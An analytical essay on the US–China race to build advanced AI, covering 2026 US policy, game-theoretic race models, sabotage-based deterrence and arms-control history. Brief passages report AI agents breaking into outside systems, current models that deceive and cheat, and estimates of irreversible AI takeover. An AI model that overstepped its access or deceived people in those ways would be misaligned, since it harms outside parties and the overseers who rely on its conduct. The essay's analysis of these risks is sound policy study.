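American companies now face much weaker limits than these. The main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

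The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The document mentions possible future laws, and the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. But the four layers of control set no limit on the pace of development, so their direct effect on the lead should be close to zero.

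Companies have slowed down a little more than the accord asks. Besides its waiting period and training delay, Anthropic has postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones. OpenAI has halted work and scrapped a release after its agents broke into outside systems. Those pauses were responses to particular failures, so a competitor could not count on OpenAI to slow down again.

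Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the most prominent is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. The original version would have required risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It would also have replaced differing state rules with uniform national standards.

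Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how far they go:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
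- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government general power over the pace of AI development, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to be able to do all AI research. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are today.

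### How long safety work needs

Some safety work can be done in weeks. Anthropic used its training delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Lifland is right that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it was well worth it. The example also shows that safety depends on how many people and chips a company assigns to it, as well as on the length of the delay. A company that doubles its security team can do more in the same month without giving China extra time to catch up.

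Learning to control much more capable AI is a research problem, and nobody can say when it will be solved. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help because current models can deceive people and cheat, which lets researchers study these problems directly. In his November essay, he went further and wrote that "with the right choices" developers could make the risks very small.

Lifland does not believe that one or two years would give researchers high confidence in how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI did much of the safety research. In his group's illustrative example of a shorter delay, an unrestrained intelligence explosion carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and careful regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers this to around 40%. Someone who accepted numbers like these could support domestic pacing and still consider it nowhere near enough.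 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

It is unclear whether Amodei or Lifland is right, because researchers have never aligned a system more capable than themselves and so have no record from which to estimate how long it takes. Amodei has a commercial reason to prefer an answer that lets Anthropic keep building. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, and it could be too pessimistic if AI speeds up safety research as much as it has sped up other research.

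The formula gives the Chinese slowdown that each view requires. With a five-month lead and American companies working at half speed, a one-year delay is possible only if Chinese companies slow to about 70% of the normal American speed. A two-year delay requires them to slow to about 60%. The follower effect and tight chip controls might conceivably slow them that much. A ten-year delay requires them to slow to 52%, nearly the same speed as the Americans, and it is hard to see why they would do that for so long unless Beijing had decided they should.

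## When is holding back the better choice if the rival may not?

American companies that slow down alone might gain five months to a year of delay before losing the lead. Whether that is worth it depends on how much danger the delay removes, how bad losing would be, and what each government expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps with the last of these.

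### The same facts, two different games

Suppose both countries would be safer if neither raced than if both did, and each would fare worst if it alone held back. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether to race, because it doesn't settle whether a country is better off racing alone or holding back together with its rival.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing with the numbers below. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

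| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets more by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, when each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs.

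Now suppose that racing is more dangerous and a lead is worth less. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the value if both sides race falls from 2 to 1.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare. The United States now does better by holding back if China does, and still does better by racing if China races. If we treat the numbers as exact, holding back is the better choice whenever China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and reassurance are therefore valuable. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, they would achieve nothing unless cheating also carried a penalty.

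Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone slightly less than the second table does, to 3, because they doubt that a lead would bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those numbers a country still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race.

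In several models, the players' best choice changes as the danger rises. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's AI gets ahead of the safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, the only stable outcome is for both to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China.

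*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gets similar results for two states and adds a case in which only the weaker one races. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake. This case is close to what American politicians warn about, and it depends on how dangerous the laggard thinks the technology is.

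Caution may be the better choice only when the danger is very high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a reckless player may lose everything. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes stable once the risk of that loss reaches about 52%, but mutual recklessness also remains stable until the risk reaches 92%.

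In that game, a reckless player ruins only itself. A catastrophe that hits everyone gives each side less reason to be careful, because a careful country would still suffer from its rival's mistakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the shared catastrophe therefore doesn't affect either side's choice, and both race for fear of coming second, however large the catastrophe is. This goes too far if one country's restraint noticeably lowers the total risk, because the size of the catastrophe then matters to its choice.

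### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

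A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own safety level, s. Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or any rival's. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if the result is 1 or more. Extra rivals raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

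How much the teams know also changes what they do. If they all know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on how far ahead it is. It can be careful with a big lead, but if the second team is right behind, it has to drop nearly all its precautions to stay in front.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

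| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners.

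If the model is right, news that China has nearly caught up could itself be harmful, because it could persuade American companies that they would lose by being careful. But the teams in that model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. The longer a company can hide a new capability, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to stop holding back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise finds that mutual restraint between countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance. Two countries that are trying to hold back therefore need to know how close the other is, even though that knowledge can also start a race.

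### Leaders, laggards and companies

Real countries can also wait, and one of them usually starts ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states, a leader and a laggard, that can deploy a risky technology immediately or first learn how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will skimp on safety for a chance at an advantage. In that case, the risk to both states falls if the laggard catches up.

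A lead of a few months over a hostile China could thus be more dangerous than either parity or a lead of several years. This weakens the case for using chip controls to widen the gap, unless they can widen it a lot. But Roussel and colleagues disagree about parity, because in their model the pressure to race is greatest when the two states are level.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety improvements can backfire. States that have been avoiding the riskiest technologies may be tempted to deploy them once they become safer. If governments then took more risks, they could offset part of what researchers gained from a slowdown.

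Companies have the same problem with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers, each of which gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but bears only part of the extra danger. In an unrestrained race, the three take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes a 75% chance that this race ends in catastrophe, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a common limit on research, set at the level best for all three companies, would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

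If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. This supports Amodei's and Altman's reluctance to slow down alone.

### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows what a government has to believe before holding back makes sense. Let an American lead be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a Chinese lead v. The value of v reflects how much risk of catastrophe the government would accept to avoid a Chinese lead. At v = 0.5, it would be equally happy with a certain Chinese lead and a coin toss between an American lead and a catastrophe. At v = 0.9, it would accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, v corresponds to 1 − e, the payoff to a team when a rival succeeds.

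Suppose that racing brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 90% chance that the United States leads. Holding back brings a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise a 40% chance of leading. The risk stays well above zero because China may still cause a catastrophe. The expected values are:

- Racing: 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1v)
- Holding back: 0.85 × (0.4 + 0.6v)

Racing is better when v is 0.5, by 0.76 to 0.60, but holding back is slightly better when v is 0.9, by 0.799 to 0.792. The two are equal when v is about 0.88. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from v = 0.5.

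| Change | Racing | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.595 |
| Chinese lead worth 0.9 | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| Holding back removes all risk of catastrophe | 0.760 | 0.700 |
| Racing brings a 40% risk of catastrophe | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Holding back keeps an 80% chance of leading | 0.760 | 0.765 |

At v = 0.5, removing the whole risk of catastrophe would not justify reducing the chance of leading from 90% to 40%. But a milder policy that lowered the risk by only five percentage points would be worthwhile if it kept the chance of leading at 80%. So would a rule that cut both the risk and the chance of leading by one point, which gives an expected value of about 0.765. Ordinary safety rules, which might shorten the lead by a few days, are therefore much easier to justify than a long unilateral pause, even for someone who greatly fears a Chinese lead.

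The calculation so far treats China's behaviour as fixed. If China matched American restraint, the risk might fall to 5% and the American chance of leading might stay at 80%, which would give restraint a value of 0.855 when v is 0.5. Holding back would then be better than racing if China was more than about 63% likely to follow. If the United States made its restraint conditional on China's, it could accept worse odds, because it would lose only some time if China did not follow.

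### Would a short lead bring lasting power?

The value of v depends partly on what the leader could do with its lead. People who want to race often expect a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough superiority to "achieve complete world domination". They expect huge numbers of AI workers to speed up science and industry, and the leader to turn the results into weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that such AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

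Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate a rival. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons such as drones, which better software does not immediately produce, so China's factories could make up for somewhat weaker models. The country that is behind could also steal the leader's model. On a five-level security scale where the top level can withstand the most determined attacks by powerful states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.

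The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a lead of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

A five-month lead would probably not bring lasting dominance at the present rate of progress, but it might if AI research became many times faster. Someone who expects such an intelligence explosion should rate a Chinese lead as a worse outcome, but should also expect a greater danger of catastrophe from racing, which is a reason to hold back. Expecting an intelligence explosion therefore does not by itself settle whether to hold back.

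### How bad would a Chinese lead be, and for whom?

The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use an advantage in AI to abolish free elections and make totalitarian rule permanent, at home and abroad. Even if it did not, a rival that could overpower the United States would be a grave threat to its security. These are good reasons for an American official to strongly prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but much weaker reasons to fear a Chinese company having the best model for a few months.

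Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that it is good for the world. The second claim requires an American victory to be much better for people in general than a Chinese one. Someone in Taiwan might well think it is, while someone in Brazil might see less difference and worry more about a catastrophe risked without their consent. Chinese leaders who think American dominance would be intolerable have the same reason to race as American leaders who think that of Chinese dominance.

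An American lead might also turn out badly for Americans, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. If this risk lowered the value of an American lead from 1 to 0.8, holding back would be the better choice in the worked example once a Chinese lead was worth about 0.71, instead of 0.88.

The right value also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If it means a very destructive cyberattack, an American could reasonably prefer a large chance of one to lasting Chinese domination. If it means human extinction, a value of 0.5 is hard to defend, because few people would accept a 50% chance of everyone dying to keep China from leading. Some might, though. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and his co-authors, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit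 risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

### Does it matter who builds a system that nobody controls?

Rendall and colleagues argue that any analysis of the race is "drastically incomplete" if it ignores that people could lose control of a superintelligence, whichever country builds it. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. However, an AI that seeks power may not be able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

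In the worked example, who leads matters only if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the risk were 90% with racing and 85% with holding back. The difference is still five points, but holding back now scores higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.095 for racing, even when a Chinese lead is worth only 0.5. Holding back raises the chance of survival by half, from 10% to 15%, which outweighs the smaller chance of leading. This is why people who think racing would almost certainly end in disaster tend to care little about who is ahead.

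Aschenbrenner used the danger of misalignment as an argument for racing. He wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If American developers were much more careful than Chinese ones, holding back could even increase the risk by letting the less careful side win. In the example, if holding back raised the risk from 20% to 25%, racing would be better even for someone who did not mind which country led.

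Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes that China would not attack first, that Beijing would accept American terms or lose a war at an acceptable cost, and that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. The plan is also in tension with itself, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and a government that always puts staying ahead first will always think that too risky. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports building a lead and then slowing down much better than it supports racing all the way.

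### Could threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

A country that raced for dominance might provoke an attack before achieving it. States that feared a rival's rise have started preventive wars, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. But they add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

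In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use this danger to keep the peace. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China in military AI, but here they argue against a bid for sole dominance. They expect rivals to sabotage any such bid before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a country could also poison a rival's models or attack its chip supply, and that the threat alone might make countries police themselves.

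If MAIM worked, a country would gain much less by racing alone, because a rival would destroy the project before it brought any advantage. That could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A country that held back would also have some way of stopping one that did not. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It concludes that states will feel the urge to sabotage anyway, and that the task is to make that urge stabilising.

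For the threat to work, though, each side must be able to tell when the other has gone too far. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks the proposal understates how hard this is. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how capable its AI models are. A government might miss a real bid for dominance or, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there.

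The threat could also become less believable. AI might make computer systems so secure that cyberattacks no longer worked, leaving missile strikes on a nuclear power as the only option. Better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips, perhaps spread over many sites, so destroying the largest data centres would delay dangerous AI without preventing it. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

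Each government must also believe that the other considers advanced AI worth attacking over. Leaders who do not expect superintelligence soon may not take such a threat seriously, and it is far from clear that China's leaders expect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't rule out deterrence, because racing could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which is more dangerous. Deterrence would have the best chance against a large Chinese project in a few known data centres, and very little against one that American intelligence had not found. A Western government that held back could keep sabotage in reserve, but it would be unwise to count on it to make up for a lost lead.

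## What does the record of arms control show?

Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to hold back from a dangerous weapon without knowing what their rivals would do. Some rivals held back in response, others carried on openly, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly broke it for more than fifteen years. Supporters and opponents of AI restraint can both find cases that support their position.

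### The hydrogen bomb

The debate most like today's took place in secret in the autumn of 1949. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need about that long, but the test still shocked officials, who considered the country technologically backward. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

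The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that it opposed an all-out effort, although it thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and that the United States could answer an attack with the atomic bombs it already had.

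President Truman rejected advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb because he could not be sure that Stalin would hold back too, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). It quotes the chemist Harold Urey's version of the argument: "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race". *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, reproduces a 1945 letter in which Teller told Fermi that if the weapon was possible, scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it. Truman announced in January 1950 that work would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

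The United States exploded its first true hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and Stalin had ignored the example. York was not a natural opponent of the weapon, having been the first director of Livermore, a laboratory that competed with Los Alamos to design hydrogen bombs. He described two possible outcomes.

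In the worst plausible outcome, the Soviet hydrogen bomb arrives in 1955, as it really did. But the Soviet Union had tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and York thinks that test would have set off an American crash programme with better computers and more theory than in 1950. The United States would then have had its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would hardly have mattered, because going from a prototype to a large number of weapons takes years. The outcome York thinks most probable is an early version of the follower effect. In it, the Soviet bomb comes only in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists can't learn from the American test of 1952 that a much better design exists.

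York argues convincingly that waiting would have been fairly safe, but his case for what it would have achieved is weaker. He admits that the chance of avoiding the weapon altogether was much less than even. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have continued either way. Soviet weapons scientists said they learned nothing useful from the fallout of the 1952 test, so the follower effect may have been smaller than York thought.

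Waiting was safe partly because the United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design that could destroy almost any target. A country that falls behind in AI might have no such substitute. A company can also run a new model on thousands of chips within days, so a lead of a few months would matter more than it did with bombs.

### Three halts in nuclear testing

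In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of nuclear tests and announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had already planned, and the Soviet Union started again that autumn. By early November, with talks on a test ban under way in Geneva, all three had stopped. None of them exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years, although they had no treaty or inspectors.

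On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did two days later. It exploded more than 50 nuclear devices in about two months, including the largest in history. Soviet scientists must have spent many months preparing for this while the halt on testing was still in force. The United States had let its preparations lapse. It managed an underground test within two weeks but could not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

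The Soviet Union gained some time and knowledge by breaking the testing halt, but it did not gain nuclear superiority. In June 1963 President Kennedy tried again, promising that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The practical lesson for an AI pause is to stay ready to restart. Washington could keep chips, data and staff in place during a pause, so that China would gain less by breaking its word.

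Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt went worse. He stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and that nobody could verify a ban. The two governments were already disputing a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American arguments about Soviet cheating kept that treaty from passing the Senate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Gorbachev extended his halt several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, then ended it in February 1987.

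Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing is a clear example of a rival using the time and giving nothing back. But restraint that fails to stop a rival can still make a later agreement easier to check. The halt led the Soviet Union in 1986 to let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near its main test site, after decades of objecting to foreign monitors. Two years later, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site.

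### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. It gave up little, because American officials thought the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons would deter an attack. Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors.

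The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It created a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Western intelligence agencies began to understand the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

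The secret Soviet programme is the best historical evidence for the view that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat. Thousands of people kept the secret, and the institutes' civilian work gave them good cover. It is weaker evidence that the United States should have kept its own weapons, because an American programme would not have prevented the Soviet one and Moscow is not known to have gained any military advantage from cheating. The known victims were Soviet citizens who lived downwind of the plant. A secret AI project could likewise endanger its own country first, and the harm from an AI accident might spread beyond one city.

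### The withdrawals of 1991 and the anti-satellite pledge

The best example of quick reciprocity came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do something similar but didn't wait for an answer. Gorbachev responded eight days later with comparable cuts. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty. There was also no verification, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

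Conditions were unusually good. After the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, these weapons had few plausible targets left. A failed coup in Moscow that August also made both governments fear that someone else might get hold of Soviet warheads. If Chinese and American leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as they fear each other, they might act as quickly. Neither government seems close to that yet.

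The United States made a smaller gesture in April 2022, when it promised to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites. A Russian test five months earlier had left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, a danger to every country's satellites. More than 30 other countries made the same promise, but China and Russia did not, and both voted against a United Nations resolution in favour of it. Neither carried out such a test in the next three years, but they may not have been planning any, so it is hard to credit the pledge. The United States gave up very little by making it, because its military had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite.

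### Racing against a mistaken estimate

The United States and Britain began their atomic bomb programme largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission. But in 1942 German officials decided against a large industrial effort to build a bomb, and in late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress German scientists had made. The Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people, did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

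The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, analysts with photographs from the first spy satellites had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, fewer than the United States already had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

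In both cases the correction came after the programmes had acquired budgets, factories and political supporters. Sam Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" could have had the same effect if officials had believed it. But governments also underestimate their rivals, as Biopreparat showed. As long as foreigners can test Chinese AI models, estimates of their abilities should be more accurate than the Cold War overestimates and underestimates were.

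### Treaties that held and treaties that lapsed

Negotiated limits have usually lasted longer than one-sided ones. The table compares five of them.

| Agreement | In force | How the parties check compliance | Main successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | International inspectors account for nuclear material | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared; Iraq cheated, and North Korea left and built a bomb |
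| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No inspections | Most countries have no known programme; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Satellites and on-site inspections | Destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles; Russia later built a banned type, according to the United States, which then withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Inspections of weapons sites and chemical factories | Members destroyed all the stocks they had declared by 2023; Syria kept and used hidden weapons |
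| New START | 2011–2026 | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | The last figures exchanged showed both sides within the launcher limits; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

Inspections seem to help, since the worst cheating took place under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. But once relations between Washington and Moscow had collapsed, inspections could not save the INF Treaty, which covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, or New START, which limited long-range nuclear forces. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia stopped sharing information under New START a year after it invaded Ukraine. A crisis over Taiwan could end an AI agreement in the same way, even if neither side had broken its rules.

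Critics of arms control think that democracies also react too slowly when the other side cheats. According to NIPP (2026), an American think tank, Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, so it keeps to agreements that its opponents have abandoned. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty for another five years. A five-year delay would be far too long with AI. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) writes that the United States now faces two nuclear peers, and that what deters one may not be enough to deter the other.

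An agreement that eventually fails can still be worth having. The INF Treaty kept a class of missiles out of Europe for about three decades. A treaty that kept AI developers from the most dangerous work for even two years could be valuable if safety researchers used the time well.

Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Gorbachev's rise to power before the INF Treaty is an example. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so a similar opening may have to come from something other than a new leader.

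### Why inspectors can see too much

Countries rarely agree to stop arms races, even though the races are expensive for both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. But inspectors who check for banned weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how weak the rest of the army is. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that nobody is cheating without revealing so much that one side could exploit it.

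Their model has one country that could arm and another that watches it. In each period, a cheat gets the new weapon with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watching country notices it with probability τ. Let G be what the cheat would gain from the weapon and S what it would lose if the deal ended. Leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, the cheat has no reason to try if:

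(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G

A country has no incentive to cheat on an arms control deal if its expected loss from ending the deal is at least as large as its expected gain from the weapon. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes obvious, or if it fails and the other side notices. The faster a country can cheat, the larger the share of failed attempts the other side must notice to deter it. Suppose the weapon is worth 50 and the deal 20. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side needs to notice only about 17% of failed attempts. At a 20% chance it needs to notice 38%, and at 30% it needs to notice 64%.

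Inspections can also reveal too much. The inspecting country may do better by using what it has learned to attack or to build weapons of its own. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no greater than the inspected country can safely allow.

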